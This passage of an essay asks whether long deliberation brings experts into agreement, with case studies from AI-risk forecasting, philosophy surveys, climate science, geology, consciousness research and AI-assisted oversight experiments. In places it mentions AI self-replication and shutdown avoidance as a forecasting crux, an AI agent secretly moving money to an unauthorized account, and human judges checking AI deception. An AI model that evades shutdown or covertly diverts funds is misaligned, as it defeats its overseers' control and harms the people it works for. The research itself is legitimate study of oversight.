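Participants also searched for *cruxes*, which in this study were questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four questions, one of which extended to 2070.

A good crux is a question that could reasonably go either way and whose answer would make a difference. The strongest one for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

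The researchers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, which makes 121 pairs. The pair in the middle of the ranking on this question had the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers report these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, as estimated now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if testers report the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
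| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To work out the expected gap, the researchers combined the two people's chances of a positive finding into a single figure of 22.2%. This gives

(0.222 × 30.3) + (0.778 × 19.2) = 21.7

which is one point less than the present gap, or about 5% of it. (The researchers' own measure of disagreement uses logarithms and gives 5.35%.) The crux would bring Blake and Yael closer mainly by making Yael less worried if nothing alarming turned up. If testers did find the abilities, the two would be further apart than before.

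Even the expected 5% depends on whose odds are right. A consistent forecaster cannot expect to become more or less worried on average, because a present estimate should already allow for every possible answer. Yael's does:

(0.315 × 30.5) + (0.685 × 19.4) = 22.9

The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if Yael's 31.5% is the right chance of the finding, but falls to about 20.9 if Blake's 15% is right. So the expected narrowing comes from their disagreement about how likely the finding is, not from any answer that both expect to bring them closer together.

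The same rule limits how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. Several cruxes together might reduce the disagreement more than one would, but the researchers did not ask how people would respond to combinations of answers.

The answers to other questions would push the groups apart. One was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each side would therefore learn most from a change of mind among people who reason as it does. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat such a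 change as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply follow their peers.

Participants sometimes disagreed about whether an answer should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. The one-hour question that ran to 2070 was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. Ten people said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

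These conditional estimates are also fragile. Concerned participants estimated how likely they would consider a catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour, which was lower than their estimate before considering the scenario. They also expected new AI policies to have little effect on their views, yet several had changed their estimates during the project because of policy.

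### Time scales and the burden of proof

Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected that many tasks would still need humans, that robotics would progress slowly, and that people would decide not to use powerful systems widely.

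The researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The median answers were:

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

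The columns need not add up to 100%, because each figure is a separate median. The two groups' estimates of the total risk over a thousand years were 40% and 30%, much closer than their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100, which differed by a factor of about 200. This doesn't show that the groups converged, because nobody had asked them the thousand-year question at the start, and they may have been just as close before they talked.

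A survey after the 2022 tournament shows something similar. Participants had to suppose that AI able to replace human labor completely would exist by 2070. On that assumption, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, and experts put it at 6% and 7%. The experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters' for 2100 but little more than twice theirs for 2200.

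Timing explains only part of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups also had different ideas of what needs proving. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that something would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent, given how many large animals died out after humans arrived.

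A participant with the pseudonym Teshi said that sceptics tend to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the chances, while concerned people list everything that must go right for humanity to survive. If each list has five independent steps with a 50% chance each, the chance of completing either list is about 3%. The first method therefore gives a 3% chance of extinction, and the second gives 97%. Real steps are not independent, and a careful forecaster would try both lists, but the example shows how much the estimate can depend on which outcome a person treats as the default.

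The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. They wanted evidence of an AI system doing something dangerous. The concerned group thought that past rates of change were a poor guide to an unprecedented technology. Both approaches are reasonable, since theories about new technology have often been wrong, and so have assumptions that the future will resemble the past. Two months of discussion about AI gave participants few ways to test which approach works better. Rosenberg and colleagues do not know why people favor one over the other, but they suggest professional training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons.

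### What had happened by 2025

Short-term questions offer one way to test the two approaches. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes how people did. On AI, both groups had expected too little. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

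| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were clearly closer. In 2022 their prediction for the Olympiad gold medal had been 2030, and the superforecasters' had been 2035.

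The superforecasters did better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes, when superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

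Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Their success lends some support to the sceptics' habit of expecting continuity, though the AI results are a reason not to rely on that habit for questions about AI.

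The correlations between accuracy on the short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Forecasting accuracy therefore gives no reason yet to prefer either side. However, a sample of 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, could easily miss a modest link. As Morris points out, the groups had also agreed on many of the short-term questions, so the answers to those questions cannot show which group is right about 2100.

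The 2025 check scored forecasts from 2022 without asking for new ones, so it does not show whether the groups' views have since converged. The AI results gave superforecasters more reason than experts to revise their timelines, because the superforecasters' forecasts had been further off. Their own answers suggest that doing so would raise their estimates of extinction risk but leave them below the experts'. At the time of the check, the Forecasting Research Institute was preparing a panel to question experts repeatedly about AI progress. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

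### Who took part, and what they stood to gain

The difference between the experts and the superforecasters is partly one of social circles. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long worried about extinction from AI. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months arguing about extinction risk are also unusually open to strange ideas. The experts' 3% estimate may therefore be a poor guide to what AI researchers in general would say.

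Over the tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. As in a Delphi panel, losses this large could also have shifted a group's median or hidden some real convergence.

Selection affects the 2023 study differently, because the researchers looked for people who disagreed strongly and could defend their views well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. People with well-rehearsed positions may be the hardest to persuade. The study is good evidence that such people can understand each other and still disagree, but it provides little evidence about people who start undecided.

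Incentives for accuracy were weakest on the questions people disagreed about most. Reciprocal scoring rewarded people for predicting what others thought about 2100, but not for making their own estimates more accurate. People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk, and among the five best-scoring AI experts the median for extinction by 2100 was only 0.24%. Hadshar mentions some evidence that these scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions. However, superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, and a shared mistake would not have lowered their scores.

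The estimates may be less reliable than they seem. When the organizers asked members of the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the subject. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would change the estimates a thousandfold, much more than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

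## Expert disagreements that last for decades

Long academic disputes are the nearest thing we have to very long deliberation by informed people. The forecasters and AI researchers who debated extinction risk had a few months and mostly kept their opinions, whereas academics can argue about one question for their whole careers and then pass it to their students. Some of these disputes end in almost complete agreement, and others continue after everyone who began them is gone.

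### Philosophers asked twice

David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Surveys of professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020. They invited 7,685 people, mostly in English-speaking countries, to take the second survey, and 1,785 completed it. Some had also answered in 2009, so their answers show how much the same people's views changed in eleven years.

| Question | Answer | Everyone, 2020 | Asked twice: 2009 | Asked twice: 2020 |
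|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there moral facts? | Yes (moral realism) | 62% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| | No (anti-realism) | 26% | 30.6% | 27.6% |
| What is the basis of ethics? | Duties (deontology) | 32% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| | Outcomes (consequentialism) | 31% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| | Character (virtue ethics) | 37% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Is the mind wholly physical? | Yes (physicalism) | 52% | 61.1% | 59.3% |
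| | No | 32% | 24.3% | 24.9% |
| Is there a god? | No | 67% | 78.6% | 77.2% |
| | Yes | 19% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

(The "everyone" column includes people who accepted more than one answer. The other two columns leave them out, so the levels are not comparable.)

PhilPeople, the website with the results, measures movement by *swing*:

swing towards an answer = change in its share − average change across all answers to that question

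Among people asked twice, physicalism lost 1.8 points and its opposite gained 0.6. The average of these two changes was −0.6, and physicalism fell 1.2 points relative to that average, which is the swing against it. Most swings were under two points. The largest was 5.9 points, towards the minority view that one should not divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In ethics, the most popular theory of 2009 lost support, which left the three theories closer to an even split.

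These are net figures, so individual philosophers may have changed their minds more often than the table shows, but their views did not converge.

Some of their answers also depended on the order of the questions. The survey included a variant of the trolley case in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. Among philosophers who took a side on the original case, 78% or 89% would divert the trolley, depending on which case they saw first. Bourget and Chalmers checked every pair of questions and found hardly any other order effects, so this one is probably unusual, but it is sizeable and it occurred among trained philosophers considering a very famous problem.

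Agreement among specialists doesn't settle much either. In one survey, of the philosophers of religion who took a side, 78% believed in a god, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The specialists may know better arguments, or believers may be more likely to choose that specialty. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

### Has philosophy converged on anything?

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Chalmers used the 2009 results to argue that philosophers have not collectively converged on the truth about the big questions, such as how the mind relates to the body. If most philosophers had reached the truth about such a question, most of them would now give the same answer, and they don't. This argument doesn't require knowing which answer is right. Chalmers summarizes the paper in *papers on metaphilosophy*.

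*The P Word*, in Philosophy Now, notes that physicalism has majority support, although both the article's author and Chalmers think it is probably wrong.

Physicists also disagree at the frontier of their subject. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen accepts this, but argues that physics has a large body of settled theory behind the frontier, while nearly all of philosophy is frontier.

Chalmers thinks a major reason philosophers keep disagreeing is that opponents of an argument can nearly always deny one of its premises without giving up much else they believe. His own best-known argument is an example. It concerns a "zombie", a being physically identical to a person but with no experiences. If zombies are conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible, then physical facts do not guarantee experience, and physicalism is false. Physicalists can reply that zombies are not conceivable, or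 that they are conceivable but not possible. Decades of debate have worked out both replies in detail without forcing physicalists to adopt either. In a 2020 survey, 16% of philosophers said zombies are not conceivable, 37% said they are conceivable but not possible, and 24% said they are possible.

One reply is that questions stop counting as philosophy once they are solved. Physics, psychology and linguistics all began as parts of philosophy and became separate disciplines once people found reliable methods for their questions. A survey of the remaining questions is bound to find disagreement. Chalmers accepts that this explains part of the pattern. But the questions about mind, free will and morality are still part of philosophy after centuries of work.

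Others reply that progress lies in narrower results. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) lists Daniel Stoljar and Bryan Frances among the optimists. Stoljar argues that a label such as "the mind–body problem" covers a series of different problems, some of which philosophers have solved. Frances points to widespread agreement on more modest claims, such as that a particular argument fails. But according to LSE's summary of the paper, most publications seem to increase disagreement.

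The optimists may well be right that philosophy makes progress. Knowing which arguments fail is useful, but it doesn't tell anyone what to value. The surveys give no support to the hope, discussed earlier, that ethics would converge under ideal conditions, though they don't refute it either, because working philosophers are far from ideal reasoners.

### Forty years of one temperature range

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm, on average, if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It has a correct value, but scientists cannot measure it directly. In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney had results from two groups of modelers, one near 2°C and the other near 4°C. The panel allowed half a degree on either side, which gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later took over the work of estimating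 climate sensitivity.

| Assessment | Likely range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | About 3°C |
| UN panel, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| UN panel, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
| UN panel, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | None |
| UN panel, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

So after 34 years of research the range was back where it started, and eight years later it was half as wide. (The early reports gave no probability for their ranges, so the widths are only roughly comparable.)

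In 2013 the difficulty was that simple calculations from the warming since the nineteenth century gave low values, while many models gave higher ones. Researchers then found that the oceans had warmed unevenly, in a pattern that probably reduced total warming, which would make the low values underestimates. Satellite observations of clouds and reconstructions of ancient climates improved in the same period.

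A team of 25 scientists led by Steven Sherwood put these pieces together in 2020, after several years' work. They combined three lines of evidence: physical processes such as cloud formation, the historical warming, and past climates such as the last ice age. When estimates are independent and their errors follow a bell curve,

1 ÷ (combined error)² = sum of 1 ÷ (each error)²

Three estimates of 3°C, each with a typical error of 1.2°C, combine into one with a typical error of 0.7°C. None of the three has become more precise, and the gain depends on the estimates being independent. Sherwood's team got a range of 2.6 to 3.9°C, close to the UN panel's 2021 range.

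New evidence therefore mattered a great deal, but the experts decided how to use it through argument. Estimates from the newest climate models in 2021 varied more than those from the previous generation, ranging from 1.8 to 5.6°C compared with 2.1 to 4.7°C. If the panel had still based its range on the spread of the models, it would have reported a wider one. Instead, the experts accepted a different standard, which gives less weight to models that fit the past badly.

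The old range may also have lasted for reasons other than evidence. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in 1998 that experts kept it as an anchor while changing what they took it to mean. The dispute isn't over. In 2023 James Hansen, whose group supplied the high estimates in 1979, estimated 4.8°C, plus or minus 1.2°C.

### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass, citing matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists, particularly in the United States, rejected the idea for half a century, partly because nobody could explain what would move a continent. They had the same fossils as Wegener but interpreted them differently, for example by supposing that land bridges between the continents had since sunk.

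Evidence from the sea floor ended the dispute. Lava that cools at a mid-ocean ridge records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that if new sea floor spreads out from a ridge, it should carry matching magnetic stripes on either side. The widths of the stripes should also match the dates of the reversals, which other scientists were working out from lava on land. The last reversal was 780,000 years ago, so if the floor moves 4 cm a year, the newest stripe should reach 31 km from the ridge.

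By 1966 ships had recorded very symmetrical stripes with the right proportions. Someone who believed in fixed continents had no reason to expect them. Within a few years most geologists, including former opponents, accepted that continents move. J. Tuzo Wilson, who had rejected drift in the 1950s, became a leading author of the new theory. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys rejected the theory until he died in 1989.

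For fifty years before that, most American geologists had wrongly agreed that continental drift was false. Supporting drift could harm a young geologist's reputation, so the pressure to conform favored the wrong answer.

### Two theories of consciousness

Researchers can try to produce a decisive measurement deliberately, for example through an adversarial collaboration (the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term) like the one on AI risk, but in which the rivals predict an experiment's results before anyone sees the data. The study of consciousness seemed to need one. In *Unpacking the Complexities of Consciousness*, Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025) describe a polarized field that has not converged on any theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), a survey of more than 400 experiments found that researchers could largely predict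 from an experiment's design alone which theory it would support.

The collaboration began in 2018 and tested two theories. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central role. In *integrated information theory*, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the theory's supporters think the best network for this is towards the back of the brain.

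*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports the results. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analyzed the data. They showed faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols to 256 people for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull. Participants watched for a few target images, so the team could separate seeing an image from doing a task with it.

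| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity show what a person sees? | At the back: the team found both the kind of image and its orientation there | At the front: the team found the kind of image, but little or no trace of orientation |
| How long does the signal last? | As long as the image: true at some electrodes, but not for orientation | A burst when the image appears and another when it goes: the team found only the first burst |
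| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back, throughout: the team did not find this | Front and back, briefly: not on the agreed measure, though an additional one supported it |

Each theory failed a prediction that its own supporters had accepted as important. Kahneman, who advised the project, had warned its leaders that adversaries do not change their minds, saying that "their IQ leaps 15 points" when a result is inconvenient.

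The reactions showed that he was right. At the announcement in 2023, Quanta Magazine reports, Melanie Boly said that the results supported integrated information theory. She suggested that limited sampling explained the missing synchrony. Stanislas Dehaene, the main architect of workspace theory, suspected that the second burst was missing because people's minds had wandered. A later defense of his theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, objects that the experimenters used only clearly visible images, and so could not test the theory's central claims about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

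Critics outside the project were harsher. The New York Times (2025) reports that 124 experts signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and said the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who helped write the letter, saw no sign that the results had affected either theory.

A little arithmetic shows how a supporter can lose a test and stay a supporter. A theory predicts a result only with the help of further assumptions, for instance that the electrodes are in the right places. Let *a* be the supporter's confidence in those assumptions. Suppose the prediction cannot fail if the theory and the assumptions are all true, and otherwise fails equally often whichever of them is false. After a failure,

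new odds on the theory = old odds × (1 − *a*)

Someone who starts out 80% confident in the theory drops to 29% after the failure if they were 90% confident in the assumptions. If they were only 50% confident in the assumptions, they drop to 67% and still believe the theory.

Agreeing on methods in advance is supposed to fix *a* at a high value, but some doubts arise only afterwards. Doctors place electrodes where patients need them, and only 12 were in the early visual areas that mattered for the synchrony prediction, compared with 472 at the front. This sparse coverage is a partly reasonable excuse for the result, and Ferrante and colleagues mention it themselves. They also acknowledge that the test concerned where in the brain each theory applies, so theorists could change the location and keep the mathematical core.

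*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for further tests in monkeys and mice. Its authors include supporters of both theories, but the tests may mostly persuade people outside the dispute. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds".

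### A dispute that the rivals settled together

One of Kahneman's own disputes was an exception. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, using a smartphone app that asked people how they felt at random moments, found that happiness kept rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee, and published a joint conclusion in 2023.

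Both had been partly right. For most people, happiness kept rising with income, but among the least happy 15 to 20%, it rose until about $100,000 and then levelled off. The 2010 study had used yes-or-no questions, and so many people said yes to the ones about happiness that the answers could hardly improve. The study had therefore in effect measured unhappiness, which stops falling above a certain income.

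They needed only a new hypothesis about data they both already trusted, and it let each keep part of his original finding. The consciousness researchers had no such compromise available, and they were defending theories they had spent decades on. One success doesn't show how often the method works, and people are more likely to hear about the collaborations that ended well.

### When a leading scientist dies

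The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die, not because they are persuaded. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested something close to this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the subfields of 452 eminent American life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientist lived.

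After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published much less in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published over 8% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had enough control over grants or journals when they died to block rivals directly. Azoulay and his co-authors think outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. They also found that fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's close collaborators still had that control.

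This is good evidence that a leading scientist's presence affects who works on a subject and which ideas they pursue. It is not evidence that the scientist was wrong, or that the newcomers disagreed with the scientist about anything in particular. The study also did not measure belief, and a field can change direction without anyone in it being persuaded, because different people are writing the papers.

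In the philosophy surveys, the share of philosophers in leading departments who believe in a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not rest on experience) rose from 71.1% in 2009 to 74.8% in 2020. Among the people surveyed both times, it fell from 73.9% to 71.5%. Someone who saw only the department figures might have thought that the arguments for a priori knowledge were persuading people.

Planck's rule is also too pessimistic as a general account. Most geologists who accepted continental drift in the 1960s did so in the middle of their careers.

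### What closes a dispute

| Dispute | Length | State | What both sides accepted as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | About 55 years | Closed | Magnetic stripes that matched independent dates |
| Income and happiness | 13 years | Joint conclusion | One set of data |
| Climate sensitivity | Over 40 years | Range halved | Several lines of evidence, and eventually a way to combine them |
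| Theories of consciousness | Over 30 years | Open | Predictions, but not what a failure would mean |
| Mind and ethics in philosophy | Centuries | Open | None |

The cases are hand-picked, so the pattern is only suggestive. Time alone explains little, since the shortest dispute in the table ended in agreement while the longest did not, and the climate range stayed the same for decades before it narrowed.

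A decisive measurement helps most to settle a disagreement, but a measurement is decisive only if people already agree on what its result would mean. Geologists on both sides trusted magnetometers and the dating of lava. The consciousness researchers had better equipment and far more explicit predictions, but they still disagreed about the result because they had no shared view of which part of a theory a failed prediction counts against.

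For experts to agree, holding out must also make their work harder. After 1966, a geologist who rejected drift had to find another explanation for the magnetic stripes on the seafloor, and had less and less to discuss with colleagues who were using the theory to explain earthquakes and mountain ranges. A philosopher, by contrast, can reject physicalism without affecting the rest of their work. But pressure to agree works whether or not the answer is right. Concern for reputation kept American geologists united against drift for decades. For experts to agree on the right answer, the pressure has to come from the evidence and not from colleagues.

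Ethics has little evidence that could settle a disagreement as the magnetic stripes did. If a consequentialist's theory implies that one should push the man off the footbridge, critics count that against the theory, but the consequentialist can accept the implication. In 2020, 22% of philosophers said that one should push him.

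## Experiments with split-up, AI-assisted and AI-simulated deliberation

Iterated amplification would split a problem into pieces and give each to someone who works on it briefly and may never see the rest, unlike a philosopher who spends thirty years on the whole problem. A few experiments have tried splitting problems this way with people, on a far smaller scale than the tree of copies in HCH. Others have tested debate with human judges, AI systems that help groups deliberate, and AI agents that stand in for a group's members.

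### Ten minutes per person

In autumn 2018 Ought, a research organization that studied how to divide up thinking, ran a relay for programmers. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical problem, then handed their notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. One of the simpler problems was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each.

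The low success rate is hard to interpret. Fifteen of the 40 problems passed through five people or fewer, so they received at most 50 minutes of work. Some players could not have solved the problems alone either, as Ought (2018) acknowledged in a progress report. One relay's answer was not counted as correct even though it was within 0.00000001 of the right answer.

The longest relay, with 41 players, probably failed because of one faulty line of code that nobody found in their ten-minute turn. One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. These experiences support the worry that a tree of short-lived thinkers loses whatever its members fail to write down, but also show that good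 notes can reduce the loss.

Ought also tried splitting questions into a tree of smaller ones, which is closer to amplification. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from AI research organizations worked this way on questions mostly taken from a school reading test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. AI copies could work on many pieces at once, so slowness matters less for amplification than accuracy. Ought was confident that its participants could learn to answer such questions reliably, but thought the trials had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

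### Judging an argument one step at a time

The next experiment measured accuracy. Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review and write a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was to be true. A claim passed only if every step passed.

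| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The researchers also chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the data, to keep false acceptances rare. With three other settings, the step-by-step method was 67%, 59% and 55% accurate. Ought concluded that the method could detect some bad arguments but was brittle, because different judges gave very different estimates for the same step. The results don't show whether the extra level of subclaims helped.

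Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. In one case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were about the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the difference, and the opposing expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation could show that something was missing. The method also rejected true claims when the evidence was in the tone of a whole paragraph rather than in any single sentence.

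Requiring every step to pass has a cost, which Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyze mathematically. Each extra check gives a reviewer another chance to catch a false claim, but also another chance to reject a true one by mistake. One of their examples is an organizer who checks a conference schedule by picking requirements at random. Suppose there are ten requirements and a faulty schedule breaks one of them. The organizer always notices the broken one on reaching it, but also raises a false alarm on 2% of the sound ones. Then

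chance that a sound schedule passes n checks = 0.98ⁿ

chance that the faulty schedule passes n checks = (0.9 × 0.98)ⁿ

After five checks, a sound schedule passes 90% of the time and the faulty one 53%. After twenty, the rates fall to 67% and 8%. Small checks are worthwhile if they are easy enough that the reviewer makes far fewer mistakes on each than on one big check.

This reasoning depends on knowing the chance that a check will expose an error. That chance is known for a schedule because the list of requirements is fixed. Zhang and colleagues restrict their theory to statements that are definitely true or false, so it gives no assurance about a question such as what an hour of someone's time is worth.

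### Letting a model do the splitting

Since then, researchers have used language models to divide the tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) had a model split up questions, answer the parts it was confident about and pass the rest to people. This helped when the parts were independent, but hurt when someone had to weigh them together or when the task needed expertise the people lacked.

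In one case, an AI agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. The model divided its review of the agent's conduct into 14 questions about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all of them with high confidence and passed none to a person, but none of the questions was about whether the agent was behaving suspiciously. As with forgetting the disruption from building a tram line, the conclusion can be wrong even if every answer is correct, because an important question was never asked.

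*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a revised method in which the model states the overall aim and explains why each part is relevant. The 3,957 questions included whether an AI system was being deceptive and whether its plan was safe. Three-person committees were 62.5% accurate without the model's help and 64.5% accurate with it. Help raised their accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on questions the model got right when working alone, but lowered it from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions the model got wrong.

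We would expect this pattern if people mostly adopted the model's answers. On one set of questions, about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the parts, which left people little to do except review its work. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of conditions doesn't establish that the help caused the differences. If it did, the result is discouraging for amplification, which relies on a person noticing when the copies are wrong.

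The form of AI assistance can affect how accurately people judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences written by an AI. A separate AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. When the researchers kept its confident verdicts and gave the other sentences to people, accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people could see the evidence the fact-checker had found. People relied too heavily on the fact-checker when they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. The evidence stopped helping once people had more practice, so a method that works in a short trial may need revising later.

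### Debate with human judges

Most debate experiments use reading-comprehension questions about a story that the debaters can read and the judge can't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters who could quote from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help.

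These gains are substantial, but the comparisons favor debate. Consultancy is a weak baseline because the adviser so often has to defend a false answer, and anyone who can't read a story will benefit from seeing parts of it. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a text write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. These arguments did not help readers who had not seen the full text, but selected passages from it did. Some of debate's benefit may therefore come from the quotations rather than from the contest between debaters.

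Debate has less of an advantage when judges can see the same evidence as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on several kinds of task. Debate clearly beat an unaided judge when only the debaters had the text, but gave mixed results when the judge had everything the debaters had. Jain and colleagues summarize the earlier experiments as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know more than the judge. In disputes about values, they often don't. If two debaters disagree about how much a commuter's hour is worth, neither has a hidden text to quote from, so we can infer little from the favorable results about how such a debate would go.

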